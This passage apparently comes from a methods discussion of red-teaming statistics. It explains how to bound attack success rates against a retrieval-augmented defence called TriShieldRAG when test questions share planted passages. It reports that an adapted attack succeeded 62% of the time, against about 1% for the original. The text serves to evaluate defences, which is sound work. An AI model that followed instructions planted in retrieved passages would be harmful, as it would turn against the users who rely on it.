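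Similar attempts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If an operator writes 100 attacks by filling in ten templates, and each template either always works or always fails, the test amounts to ten attempts and the limit is about 26%. Dahal and Xiong calculate uncertainty by resampling whole groups of ten questions, because the questions in each group share planted passages. Repeating the same 100 questions measures how much the models' answers vary between runs, but not how the models would answer other questions.

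These limits cover only chance variation among attacks of the kind tested. The original attack succeeded against TriShieldRAG once in 100 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time, and testing more documents from the original attack could not have predicted that rate.
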